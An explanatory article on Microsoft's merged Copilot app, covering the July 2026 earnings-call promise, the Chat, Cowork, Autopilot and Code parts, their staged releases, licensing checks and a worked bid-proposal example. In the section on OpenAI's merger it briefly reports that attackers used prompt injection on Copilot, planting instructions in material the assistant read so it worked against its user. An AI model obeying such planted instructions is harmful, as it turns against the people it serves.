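# Microsoft's Copilot "super app": what was promised in July 2026, what arrived and how to use and judge it

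## What Microsoft confirmed in July 2026, and why

Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. By mid-2026 the company had several, in separate applications and for different kinds of customer. On Microsoft's quarterly earnings call on 29 July 2026, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that the company would bring four Copilot functions together in one "super app". Chat answers questions and drafts text. Cowork works through tasks of several steps to a finished result. Autopilots run in the background and act without a new request each time. Code builds small applications from a description in ordinary language. Microsoft unveiled the app, called simply Copilot, on 25 September 2026 and has been releasing it in stages since.

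Cowork and the Autopilots are agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools and files, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Fortune (2026), reporting on Cowork's announcement in March, gave the example of a customer meeting, for which Microsoft designed Cowork to assemble the presentation, collect the financial figures, email the team and book time to prepare, from a single request. Ordinary Copilots, Cowork and Autopilots differ mainly in how much they wait for the user. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, describes ordinary Copilots as waiting for a prompt, Cowork as semi-autonomous, and Autopilots as acting on the user's behalf without a prompt.

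### The statement and its date

In Microsoft's published transcript (2026), Nadella said that "this quarter we will bring these Copilot experiences together, including Code". He described the result as one super app "spanning both consumer and commercial experiences" and promised more detail soon. Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Confirms Copilot “Super App” is Coming Soon* (2026), which took its quotation from The Verge, has "we are bringing" instead of "we will bring". The company's transcript is the better authority for checking the promise, and in it Nadella describes the merger as still to come.

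Nadella returned to the subject when an analyst from Morgan Stanley asked about Copilot sales. He spoke of a "flagship Super App" for people in various roles, and said he had given Copilot a PDF about return on invested capital and asked for a dashboard. Copilot brought in outside data, including the stock-market filings of the largest technology companies, and built the dashboard as a small website. A data engineer could find the underlying data model in Fabric, Microsoft's data platform, and a programmer could find the code on GitHub, its platform for storing and reviewing software. Agent 365, the console in which organisations register and limit their agents, held a record of all of it. The idea is that one person asks in one place and colleagues can pick up the result with their own tools. Nadella's story conveys this better than the formal statement, but it is a chief executive's own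 demonstration, not a test of the product.

He gave no release day, price or list of devices, and did not say whether "bring together" meant a trial version for some customers or a finished product for all. He discussed GitHub Copilot, the company's assistant for programmers, separately under products for developers, and did not name it as part of the new app.

Nadella's "this quarter we will" meant July to September, because Microsoft's financial year begins on 1 July and the call dealt with the results for April to June. The transcript is easy to misread because he had just used "this quarter" for the quarter that had ended, when he said Microsoft had introduced Autopilots, which it did in June. GeekWire took the promise to mean the end of September (*Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*, 2026). The independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote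 of "the coming quarter".

Many other reports were vaguer. The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026), citing The Verge, gave the date as "this year", as did Digital Trends' *Microsoft is making a Copilot super app* and, in French, Rochefort's *Microsoft annonce une "super-application" Copilot* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft to launch new ‘super app’ for Copilot* (2026) gave it as "later this year". A December release would be on time by these reports, but late by the transcript, which gave Microsoft until 30 September. That date was a stated plan, not a contract with customers. Microsoft opened the call with its usual notice that remarks about the future are predictions it has no duty to update.

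According to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, WeChat in China and Grab in Southeast Asia popularized the "super app", a single platform for chat, search, payments and shopping. Western companies have tried to copy the model with little success, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler calls it elusive in the West in *The Summer of 'Super Apps'*. Microsoft uses the term more narrowly, for an app that combines tools for office work and software development. Nadella mentioned neither payments nor shopping.

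### The separate Copilots

Before the merger, consumers had a free app called Microsoft Copilot. Its extras included Copilot Podcasts (audio discussions that the app made from websites and uploaded documents) and Mico, an animated blob that accompanied the voice mode. Microsoft does not publish user numbers, but GeekWire cites an estimate by the market researcher Sensor Tower of 38.5 million monthly users in July 2026, compared with 1 billion for ChatGPT.

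Microsoft 365 Copilot was the assistant for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Its app began as the all-in-one Office app, which Microsoft first renamed after the subscription, as Thurrott recounts. Businesses were the main paying customers, though private subscribers could use the app too. For a business, the assistant works within the organisation's tenant, a closed area of Microsoft's cloud that holds its users, data and rules. An employee's question can then draw on work emails and files, within limits the employer sets. A private account sits outside any employer's tenant, so two assistants with nearly the same name could answer the same question differently because they had different material to search.

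GitHub Copilot was for programmers. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft is building a super app*, put its paying subscribers at more than 4.7 million in May, with prices starting at $10 a month for the Pro version. On the July call, Nadella reported 50 million users, including those who don't pay.

Cowork and Scout were the newer parts. Cowork was for office staff who do not program, and much of it came from the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026, Anthropic had launched Claude Cowork, an agent that reads, analyses and changes files on a user's computer. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* (2026), Microsoft took the name, licensed the technology and turned the product into a Copilot feature in March.

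Scout, the first of the Autopilots, followed on 2 June. People used it in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and meetings program. According to Microsoft's announcement (2026), Scout could arrange meetings across time zones, reserve calendar time before a deadline and point out stalled decisions. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Microsoft's employees tried it first, and few people outside the company could use it. An organisation had to enrol in an early-access scheme, configure its devices through Microsoft's management tool Intune and sign a declaration. Each user also needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, even for tasks such as scheduling.

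That last requirement helps explain why critics found the range confusing. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) showed two nearly identical Copilot icons side by side on a Windows taskbar and called the arrangement "silly, confusing and annoying". Siegler joked about 17 versions of Copilot across 17 surfaces. Microsoft's explanations also changed. In *No Copilot super app at Microsoft Build but plenty of agentic fodder* (2026), the journalist Mary Jo Foley recalls that the company at first presented the Copilots as a single product, although they had different data sources, interfaces and kinds of access. Its officials later acknowledged the differences and described three separate but related offerings. By June 2026 they were moving back towards one Copilot.

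### Why Microsoft wanted one app

Two anonymous sources who knew of the project told Herrera that Microsoft had found that customers disliked moving between its Copilot tools, and that the company wanted them to see more value in Copilot. Microsoft declined to comment. Later accounts of this motive, such as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft unifies Copilot apps* (2026), rely on Herrera's report. Still, the complaints of Foley and Office Watch make the motive easy to believe. The sprawl resulted fairly directly from Microsoft's organisation, in which separate teams built the consumer and commercial Copilots until early 2026.

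On the July call Nadella gave investors a more commercial argument. He said a company can connect its customer records and its accounts to the super app, and that each connection increases use. Microsoft was adding usage charges to its fixed price per user, so more use would also mean more revenue. It had just over 30 million paid Copilot seats, out of some 450 million seats at businesses that subscribe to Microsoft 365, so it had plenty of room to grow.

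Microsoft was also responding to a threat to Office. Companies pay for Word and Excel because their staff make documents and spreadsheets there. If another company's agent can take a request and return the finished spreadsheet, staff will spend less time in Microsoft's programs, and their employer may start to question paying for them. Investors took that possibility seriously when Anthropic launched Claude Cowork. Axios reported that the launch helped set off a sell-off of nearly $1 trillion in software shares, in which Microsoft lost roughly $220 billion of market value in one week. By 9 March, according to Fortune, Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 14% since Claude Cowork's debut. Share prices move for many reasons, and Axios gave Claude Cowork only part of the blame, but the timing explains Microsoft's hurry. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting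 business users with AI agents* that Nadella wants the app to win subscriptions and to keep newer AI companies from pushing aside the lucrative Office products.

Microsoft also had to defend the early lead in AI coding that GitHub Copilot had given it, against the startup Cursor and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Foley saw the super app partly as a response to Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

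These rivals are also Microsoft's suppliers. The company had put $13 billion into its partnership with OpenAI, and in the July results it booked a gain of $3.2 billion on its stake in Anthropic, with which it had built Cowork. It could hardly aim to drive either out of its products. Nadella told investors that any AI model should be replaceable by another, and that a customer's data and working context should be kept outside the model. If models become interchangeable, the valuable product is the application where people give their instructions, and Microsoft was trying to make sure that application was its own.

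OpenAI had made a similar move three weeks earlier. On 9 July 2026 it introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work and folded its separate Codex desktop app into a new ChatGPT app for Windows and Mac that combined Chat, Work and Codex. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), Work gathers information across a user's apps, produces documents, slides and spreadsheets, and can work on a project for hours. OpenAI's reasons resembled Microsoft's. In an internal memo that eWeek quotes, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo complained that "fragmentation has been slowing us down".

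The merged app annoyed both people who only wanted to chat and programmers. The chat users found new tabs for Work and Codex, and their old conversations were partly hidden. Thurrott reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted in an interview that the app was "kind of a mess". OpenAI then gave Chat and Work separate tabs at the top and put Codex in a drop-down menu. For programmers, the problems came with the update. OpenAI had told Codex users in *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* that an ordinary update would convert their program and that their existing chats and projects should remain. Vaughan (2026) writes in *After the Merger* that this went smoothly for most of them. But the update also changed the program's file name from Codex to ChatGPT, which caused a series of small problems for developers who opened the app by typed command.

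Microsoft was about to attempt the same thing with more products, and for private and business customers at once. Thurrott doubted that it would do better, given how often it had already redesigned its two Copilot apps. The Next Web expected some users to tire of it, since users had already revolted over a floating Copilot button in Office and Microsoft had to let people hide it. The same article warned that a single security flaw can do more damage when chat, code and agents share one app. Attackers had already used prompt injection on Copilot, placing instructions in material the assistant would read so that it worked against its user.

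### From the first report to the unveiling

The reorganisation came before the product, in March 2026, when Nadella put Jacob Andreou, a former executive of the social media company Snap, in charge of a single Copilot team. Mustafa Suleyman, who had run the consumer side since 2024, moved to a narrower job developing AI models. Andreou had been at Microsoft for only about a year and a half, and Foley called his task daunting.

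The public learned of the super app on 29 May, when Herrera described it in Fortune. The slogan inside Microsoft was "Delivering one Copilot", and the target was the end of summer. Herrera's sources listed four parts: chat, Cowork, Autopilot and GitHub Copilot. They also said that the app might let people switch between personal and work accounts, and that the separate Copilots would remain available outside it. The plans were not final, and the inclusion of GitHub Copilot is the least certain detail, because Nadella later promised "Code" without naming GitHub Copilot.

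Four days after that report, Nadella confirmed the plan in passing at Build, Microsoft's developer conference in San Francisco. Foley quotes him as promising "Chat, Cowork, and Code all in Copilot" for the summer. *Microsoft seeks to be AI’s center of gravity again* (Herrera, 2026) also lists Autopilot among the parts. Microsoft did not show the app during the three-hour keynote, and Foley wondered whether it was too unstable to demonstrate.

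In early July Andreou sent a memo to his organisation of 11,000 people, which the news site The Information obtained. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*, he wrote that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working" and that Copilot should concentrate on "real work". The article gave August as the reported release date, but Nadella's statement to investors at the end of July allowed for a release as late as September.

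As a preliminary step, Microsoft began on 13 August to merge the consumer app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, starting with a small group of users. Private users lost the most. Podcasts, group chats and the research tool Deep Research started to disappear on 18 August, and only subscribers to the more expensive Microsoft 365 Premium got a comparable tool in return. For business users the changes were mostly cosmetic: a new name, icon and web address. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that people could now keep a private and a work account in the same app and switch between them, with a colour to show which was in use. Microsoft said that no data would pass between the accounts, but Office Watch pointed to the risk that people would paste company material into a private chat by mistake.

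GeekWire warned readers not to mistake this merged app for the super app. It still lacked Code and the Autopilots. Redmond Channel Partner noted that Microsoft had not mentioned GitHub Copilot in the August announcement or confirmed that every Copilot would end up in one application.

Executives showed the finished design to corporate customers on 23 September and to the public two days later. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) describes three sections. Home combines Chat and Cowork. Code is for people who are not software engineers and shares its underlying technology with GitHub Copilot. Autopilot is the new name for Scout. The app also includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which Nadella had not promised in July. He now called Copilot "a new OS for work", comparing it to a computer's operating system. A free version exists, but Herrera judged that Microsoft was aiming its most capable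 technology at business customers. This is a noticeable shift in emphasis, since Nadella had announced the app for both consumers and businesses.

Microsoft can unveil a feature well before releasing it. A private preview is open only to a small group of selected customers. The Frontier program gives participants early access to features that may still change. General availability means that every customer with the right licence can use the feature. Cowork moved quickly from its announcement in March to Frontier access and then to general availability in June. Scout entered private preview and the Frontier program on the same day in June, but Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that it was due to return to private preview in September under the name Autopilot. Nadella had not specified in July which stage would count as bringing the products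 together. On 25 September, most of the new features were due to enter early testing, and Herrera found that Microsoft had set no timetable for their general release.

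## Finding out which parts you can use

Microsoft unveiled the Copilot app in September without a timetable for general release, and its parts have since reached customers in stages. The biggest step came on 17 November at Ignite, Microsoft's conference for business customers, when Home and Office in Copilot became generally available, along with Copilot Managed Runtime, which hosts applications that employees build in Copilot. Spataro (2026) wrote in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Microsoft's post about the event, that Autopilot was beginning to reach organisations in the Frontier program and that Code would become generally available "in the coming weeks".

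Chat and Cowork already existed. Microsoft gives 18 August as the start date for the updated app, which includes Chat. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide*, Cowork entered the Frontier program on 30 March and became generally available on 16 June.

The latest change came on 4 December, when Microsoft opened a preview of Code to some private subscribers. They need a Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro subscription (Giret, 2026, *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview*). They must also be in the United States or Canada and belong to the Windows Insider program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows and its apps. Organisations currently get Code through Frontier, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists its general release for December.

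| Part | Earlier stages in 2026 | Stage on 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | In the older Copilot apps; in the updated app from 18 August | Generally available | Microsoft |
| Cowork | Frontier from 30 March | Generally available since 16 June | CRN Asia |
| Home | Frontier release planned for the autumn | Generally available since 17 November | Millward, Spataro |
| Office in Copilot | Announced on 9 October | Generally available since 17 November | Microsoft, Spataro |
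| Copilot Managed Runtime | Public preview in September | Generally available since 17 November | Millward, Spataro |
| Code, for organisations | Frontier release planned for the end of September | Frontier; general availability due in December | Millward, Office Watch |
| Code, for private subscribers | None | Preview for Windows Insiders in the US and Canada since 4 December | Giret |
| Autopilot | Private preview and Frontier from 2 June, as Scout; private preview planned for the end of September | Frontier since 17 November | Millward, Spataro |

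### Checking your own access

The first thing to check is which account you are using. A Copilot licence belongs to an account, not to a person or a computer, so the available features can change when you switch between a private account and a work one. An employee whose company pays for Cowork should not expect to see it while using a private account. People who often need both accounts can open the browser version in two windows, one for each, which Office Watch sometimes finds more convenient than the app.

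What you can use with a work or school account also depends on whether the employer has assigned it a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Without one, the account still has Chat. But since 15 April 2026 it has had no Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint or OneNote, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. Users without a licence keep Copilot in Outlook, where it can draw on their inbox and calendar. They also keep agents in the Copilot app that create Word, Excel and PowerPoint content from a conversation.

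Copilot in Word is an assistant inside Word, while Office in Copilot lets people create and edit documents in the Copilot app. Merging the two Copilot apps did not change the assistant in Word, so anyone who lost it in 2026 probably lost it because of the April licensing change.

A paid licence does not include every feature. Cowork also requires usage-based billing, which an administrator has to set up. itelio's *(Updated) Copilot Cowork generally available today* warned organisations in the Frontier program that their users would lose Cowork after 1 July unless this billing was in place. An employee who has a licence but no Cowork can start by asking about billing. Office Watch complains that Microsoft rarely states which licence a new Copilot feature needs, and that several features that sound included in the subscription require credits or another licence.

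A private user can chat without paying. A Microsoft 365 subscription raises the limits and adds agents. The Premium plan includes Researcher, a tool for long, researched reports, but the cheaper Personal and Family plans do not. Only Premium and Pro subscribers can use the preview of Code.

Your country matters less than it did in the spring. When Cowork was in the Frontier program, organisations in the European Union had to switch it on explicitly, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*. This was because of the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within Europe. Cowork relied on Anthropic, so organisations had to accept Anthropic as a company that processes their data. On 5 November Microsoft announced that it was bringing Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot into the boundary. That should remove the main obstacle, but a European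 employee who still lacks Cowork has good reason to ask whether an administrator left the old setting in place.

Cowork runs in a browser, on Windows and Mac computers, and on iPhones and Android phones. The private preview of Code is much more limited. According to Punto Informatico's *Copilot Code disponibile in anteprima per gli abbonati*, it requires version 157.0.4341.60 or later of the Copilot app for Windows, a personal Microsoft account, and about 300 MB of free space for files the app downloads when the user first opens the Code tab. A Windows Insider with the right subscription but no Code tab can start by checking the app's version number.

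An organisation's update schedule can also explain a delay. Microsoft lets customers choose standard or deferred release. Cowork reached organisations on standard release in the second half of June and those on deferred release in the second half of July, so two companies with identical licences could have received it a month apart.

The Frontier program comes last because it matters only for parts that are not yet generally available. Microsoft requires the organisation to opt in and each user to have a paid Copilot licence. If either is missing, the features do not appear at all, even greyed out, so employees can't see what the problem is. Access is off by default. An administrator can turn it on for all users or specific users in the Microsoft 365 admin center by opening "Copilot", then "Settings", choosing the "View all" tab and searching for "Frontier". Microsoft warns that new features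 can take three hours to appear.

Frontier has also accepted individual subscribers since September 2025, as Hurst (2025) announced in *Microsoft Frontier Program expands to individual Microsoft subscribers*. They may still have to join another program for some early features. Microsoft releases some through the separate Microsoft 365 Insider program, and it chose Windows Insiders for the private preview of Code.

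### The September schedule and the actual releases

Home and Managed Runtime became generally available quickly. In September Microsoft told Millward that Home would reach Frontier participants "in the coming weeks", and it was generally available within eight weeks. Managed Runtime went from public preview to general availability in the same period. Microsoft introduced Office in Copilot separately on 9 October and made it generally available less than six weeks later. Autopilot was due to start with a small private preview at the end of September and had moved to the wider Frontier program by mid-November.

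Code has been slower. Microsoft planned to put it into Frontier at the end of September and make it broadly available "in the coming weeks". On 17 November Spataro also said it would be generally available "in the coming weeks". In early December, ten weeks after the end of September, the newest release of Code was another preview.

It is less clear whether Code entered Frontier on time. Microsoft's dated list of Copilot announcements has no entries from 25 September to 17 November that record Code's arrival. Office Watch named it among the Frontier features on 18 November, so participants had it by then, but it could have arrived at any point in a seven-week gap. An organisation that wants to hold Microsoft to a date should note when a feature appears in its own tenant.

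Microsoft's public roadmap is of limited help in finding out which features you can use. It covers features for business customers, and its dates are estimates. Microsoft removes an entry when a feature becomes generally available, but also when it cancels or postpones the feature, so a missing entry doesn't show whether the feature has arrived. Administrators who plan training or budgets around a date will need their own copy of the entry.

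The wording of announcements is more confusing than the dates. On 25 September Microsoft titled its main post "Introducing the new Copilot with Home, Code, and Autopilot", although none of the three was generally available then. Office Watch points out that "introducing" and "new" can refer to a finished feature, a trial for a few customers or something with no release date.

To find out how common this is, Office Watch went through the Book of News, Microsoft's official list of announcements for Ignite 2026. The list has 59 items, but many of them bundle several features at different stages of release. Office Watch split the items into 215 features and sorted each by what a customer could actually use on 18 November:

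| Status | Features |
|---|---|
| Generally available | 76 |
| Available, but at extra cost | 8 |
| In preview or limited to Frontier | 109 |
| Promised for a stated date | 8 |
| Announced without a date | 14 |

That makes 35% generally available, or 39% with the features that cost extra. The count covers all of Microsoft's products, so it doesn't show how much of Copilot was ready. Of the 76 available features, 51 belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, or to other products for developers and data specialists. That left 25 for everyone else, including security teams and customers of Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and accounting. Office Watch thought only two new features, Office in Copilot and Home, mattered in practice to people who work in Word, Excel and Outlook, and Microsoft had announced both before.

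The exact percentage depends on how finely one splits an announcement, so another reader of the same list could reach a different total. Technology conferences exist partly to show what is coming, so a large share of previews is reasonable. It is more useful to know that one announcement often mixes features at different stages of release. Home, for example, contains Today, a panel that gathers missed messages, meetings and tasks, which Microsoft had planned to put into private preview in October. The general release of Home does not by itself mean that every customer has Today, so a company should check for the panel before promising it to staff. Office Watch advises believing in a Copilot feature when the option appears on the screen.

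### What the merger changed for private users

Microsoft merged the consumer Copilot app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app in stages, starting with phones and browsers in mid-August, followed by Windows and Mac computers in mid-September. Most people did not have to do anything, but anyone who used the consumer app on a phone had to download a new version to keep using it. On computers, the new app appears to be the Copilot website in a desktop frame, so Office Watch wondered how much memory it would need.

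Microsoft moved users of the consumer app to the new one, along with their chats, images and most other content. This included people who signed in with a Google or Apple account. People who had used both the consumer app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app privately got a single combined history. Those who had the Microsoft 365 Copilot app but no subscription could now chat with Copilot for free.

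Work and personal material stayed separate, and Microsoft says employers cannot see what staff do in their personal accounts. Each kind of account has its own privacy terms, so an employer's data protection agreement does not cover what someone types into a personal account.

Microsoft moved the files that people had shared with the consumer app or created in it to OneDrive, its online storage service. Office Watch's *Microsoft’s Copilot Merge Eats Your OneDrive Space and Cuts Features* warns that these files count towards the same allowance as a user's documents and photos. Without a subscription that allowance is only 5 GB, so somebody with years of photos in OneDrive could run out of space because of pictures they had asked Copilot to draw. One advantage of the move is that old uploads and images are now in one place instead of scattered through past chats.

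Microsoft also removed several consumer features, beginning on 18 August. The loss of Deep Research probably matters most to people who used Copilot for serious work. The tool searched many sources and wrote a detailed report. Personal and Family subscribers, who do not get Researcher, can open their old reports and save them to Word but cannot create new ones. The other removals are smaller:

- **Podcasts.** Users can no longer make or open podcasts in Copilot. They could save existing ones beforehand, but only one at a time.
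- **Mico.** The animated character has left the voice mode and now appears as a tutor in Learn Live, Copilot's teaching feature. Voice conversations still work, and past ones remain in the chat history.
- **Copilot Labs.** This was the home of experimental features. Work that people made there, such as 3D models and audio clips, did not carry over. Microsoft now directs people who want early features to Frontier and to MAI Playground, a site for experiments.
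- **Group Chat.** Several people could share one conversation with Copilot. They can no longer start or continue one.

Microsoft has published two incompatible answers about what happens to old Group Chat conversations. In its general account of the merger, it promises that each group chat will survive as an individual chat with the user's own messages, and that only the other participants' prompts and images will be lost. But Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that threads, messages and images will not carry forward at all. Office Watch repeated the first version. Accounts change over in batches, so a user who still has the old app should assume the conversations will be lost and save anything important. Everyone else can check their individual chats for anything that was kept.

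The free version still includes chatting, creating images and uploading files, within limits that depend partly on how busy the service is. Users who reach a limit can wait or pay. The most important new parts of the app, agents and complex multi-step tasks, require a subscription. According to Office Watch, Microsoft has acknowledged that some people will reach their limits sooner than before.

### Whether Microsoft has left the consumer race

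Several journalists concluded from these cuts that Microsoft had given up on the general public. Bloomberg's headline on 25 September was "Microsoft abandons personal AI chatbot race with Copilot reboot". The French site Developpez.com, in *Microsoft se retire de la course aux chatbots personnels*, called the withdrawal official and said Microsoft was leaving the mass market to competitors such as OpenAI. In Israel, Kahan (2026), in *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים* ("Microsoft gives up"), argued that the company had tried to make Copilot a personal assistant to rival ChatGPT and was now retreating to Word, Excel and the workplace, where it is comfortable. Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, more mildly called it a strategic reset.

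There is good evidence for this view. Microsoft removed the features that had made Copilot sociable or entertaining, and moved its research tool to a more expensive plan. The parts it released in November were mainly for organisations. It also had little to lose, because its consumer app had only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. *Microsoft is Killing Popular Copilot Features* (Qureshi, 2026) says that the features, despite being called "popular" in the title, were cut because they had failed to win a large audience.

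Microsoft describes the change differently, though it wasn't responding directly to Bloomberg. On its support pages, it presents the merger as "a simpler, more cohesive experience for everyone" and offers help at work and at home. It says ending Group Chat is part of a focus on "streamlined, high-quality interactions", and that what it learned from Mico will influence Copilot in future. In these statements, Microsoft doesn't say whether it still hopes to catch up with ChatGPT.

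Microsoft kept the free version and still lets people sign in with a Google or Apple account, which would make little sense if it wanted only business customers. The December preview of Code even requires a personal account, so "officially withdrawn" is too strong. Microsoft seems to have stopped competing to offer a free companion for talking about anything, but it is still developing Copilot for individuals who pay for Microsoft 365. Those subscribers can expect tools for documents and small projects, often later than companies get them. People who mainly used Copilot for podcasts or group conversations have little reason to wait for a replacement.

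## Asking questions and handing over tasks in Home

Home has one input box, with a switch between Chat and Cowork. The two overlap because Chat can also write first drafts and take some actions, according to Microsoft's (2026) October list of new features. In practice, Chat replies to each message, so you can correct it straight away, while Cowork may go through many steps before you see a result. This helps if Cowork has understood the task but wastes time if it hasn't.

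A request for proposals, in which a customer invites suppliers to bid for a contract, involves both. Millward lists responding to proposals among the tasks that people can give to Cowork. Take an imaginary firm that services lifts. A hospital group has sent it forty questions and a price table to fill in within two weeks. The firm has three old proposals in SharePoint, Microsoft's storage for shared files, as well as a workbook of current prices and the transcript of a Teams call with the customer. A sensible division of the work would be:

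| Step | Best place | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Find the old proposal that is most similar | Chat | It is one question, and opening the file is enough to check the answer |
| List what the customer asked for on the call | Chat | There is only one source, and the user can name it |
| Draft answers to all forty questions | Cowork | The job needs several sources and many steps, and ends in a file |
| Fill in the price table | Excel | The figures must be exact, and Copilot in Excel links to what it changed |
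| Revise the draft with colleagues | Office in Copilot | The shared file and the conversation are side by side |
| Proofread and finish the layout | Word | The text is settled, so a chat window only takes up space |
| Send the proposal | Outlook, by hand | The email takes a minute to write, and a mistake is hard to take back |

### From the question to the answer

The firm's bid manager starts by asking Chat which old proposal covers emergency repairs in the most detail. Auto picks a model and an amount of effort, meaning how long the model works before it answers. According to Spataro, Auto balances quality, speed and cost, so a simple question like this should get a quick, cheap answer.

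Work IQ looks for the material, which is scattered across a company's emails, meetings, chats and comments on slides. Spataro argues that the hard part is recognising what matters for the question and ignoring the rest, so giving a model access to everything is not enough. In the autumn Microsoft began to extend Work IQ to Dynamics 365 and to Power Platform, its tools for building business applications. Copilot can then also find deal histories and support tickets, which would help the lift firm if it keeps its repair records there.

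How the system searches can greatly affect the waiting time. Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* describes a test of three Work IQ developer tools, called fetch, retrieve and ask. The median answer took 5.6 seconds when a separate decision service chose the tool for each question, and 22.3 seconds with the ask tool alone. Choosing the tool this way was faster on 12 of 13 questions. The test was small, was run by an employee of the company that sells the product, and used the developer tools instead of Home. It also measured speed, which matters less to the bid manager than whether Work IQ has found the right proposal.

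She can check that quickly. Since May, the Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that Chat cites have opened inside the conversation instead of in a new browser tab, according to Topedia's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint files now open inline in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). If Chat points to the 2023 proposal and she remembers a better one from 2025, she can say so in her next message.

Next she asks Chat to answer all forty questions. Auto may then show a card that recommends Cowork. If she agrees, Copilot passes Cowork her request and the relevant parts of the conversation, so she doesn't need to explain the task again. Microsoft's *Home* (2026) lists these recommendations as generally available. According to Millward, Microsoft was planning in September to have Copilot send requests to Chat, Cowork or Code automatically. The November version asks first, which is better for users because Cowork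 uses credits and takes longer.

### Which model does the work

In June, the only models Microsoft listed for Cowork were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Microsoft then added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family to Cowork and made it the preferred choice for Microsoft 365 Copilot. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol arrived in Chat, Cowork, Word, Excel and PowerPoint (Quickenden, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, 2026). By mid-November, Cowork also had GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 (Microsoft, *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026*, 2026). Any printed list of models will soon be out of date, but the menu in the app shows the current ones.

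Microsoft's own MAI models are less visible to users. On the July earnings call, Nadella said that MAI-Code-1-Flash matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost, and that MAI-Image-2.5 had cut the cost of graphics processors in PowerPoint by up to 84%. Yet in September Quickenden described Microsoft's own models as "coming soon" to Copilot. MAI models were probably already doing some routine work in the background but not yet on the menu. Spataro's November post mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic models for people who choose a model themselves.

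An employer can restrict that choice, and some customers start with fewer options. Microsoft (2026) says in its November list of new features that Cowork runs on OpenAI models in GCC, its cloud for US government bodies.

There is little reason to override Auto for most requests. Choosing a model yourself makes sense if you want to compare two models on the same difficult passage or have one model write a series of similar answers in the same style. Cowork users can also set the effort level. A Fast mode for Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol is meant for hard work that has to be done quickly.

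Auto's newest functions are still in the Frontier program. One uses a model called Microsoft-Decision-1.1 to adjust the effort at each step of a Cowork task. Unlike language models such as GPT and Claude, which compose text, a decision model rates a fixed set of possible answers. Applications can use the ratings to route a request or guide an agent, according to *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), Microsoft's announcement of the first version, claims that the model beats both language models and other decision models in speed and quality on structured decisions. Microsoft made this comparison itself, and a good choice of model does not guarantee a good proposal.

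The other new function splits a complex task among subagents, helper agents that work at the same time, each using a model suited to its part. Microsoft's example is a competitive analysis in which each subagent researches one competitor. The forty questions could be divided the same way. But if one subagent writes about repair times and another about penalties for late repairs, someone should check that the two answers agree.

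Nadella argued in July that any model should be replaceable. This depends on keeping the harness, the context, the memory and the action space separate from any one family of models. The harness is the software that passes requests to the model and runs its tools. For the lift firm, the context would be the old proposals and the transcript, the memory would be its preferences and standing instructions, and the action space would be what Copilot may do, such as create a document or draft an email. If all of this sits outside the model, Microsoft can replace Claude with GPT and the firm keeps its project. Nadella expects this to lower the cost of getting the same result and to let work continue if one supplier's model becomes unavailable.

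Cowork's history partly supports him, because the product began with Anthropic's models and now offers OpenAI's too. But models can interpret the same instruction differently, so a prompt that worked well in October may need adjusting after a change of model. Customers also come to depend on Microsoft, which holds the memory and the tools, instead of on the model supplier. Switching models doesn't help when Microsoft's own service fails. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, reports that Nadella apologised for an outage just as Microsoft was launching Office in Copilot at Ignite.

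### How Cowork works through the task

Cowork does better with specific requests. Microsoft, on its site for organisations that are introducing Copilot, divides a model prompt into five parts: outcome, inputs, final result, constraints and approvals. The bid manager could write:

- Outcome: draft an answer to every question in the attached request for proposals.
- Inputs: use our 2025 proposal for the university hospital, the current price workbook and the transcript of Tuesday's call. Do not take prices from old proposals.
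- Final result: save one Word document in my Hospital Bid folder, with a list of the questions you could not answer.
- Constraints: keep each answer under 150 words and name the source file after every factual claim.
- Approvals: ask me before you send or share anything.

The list of unanswered questions is important because it gives Cowork an acceptable way to leave a gap that it might otherwise fill with something plausible. The source names have to come out before the proposal goes to the customer, but until then they make checking much faster.

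She can drag files into the conversation or pick them from OneDrive, SharePoint or Teams, as Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* describes. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* also lists audio and video among the file types, but a transcript is safer because anyone can search it for the sentence that supports a claim.

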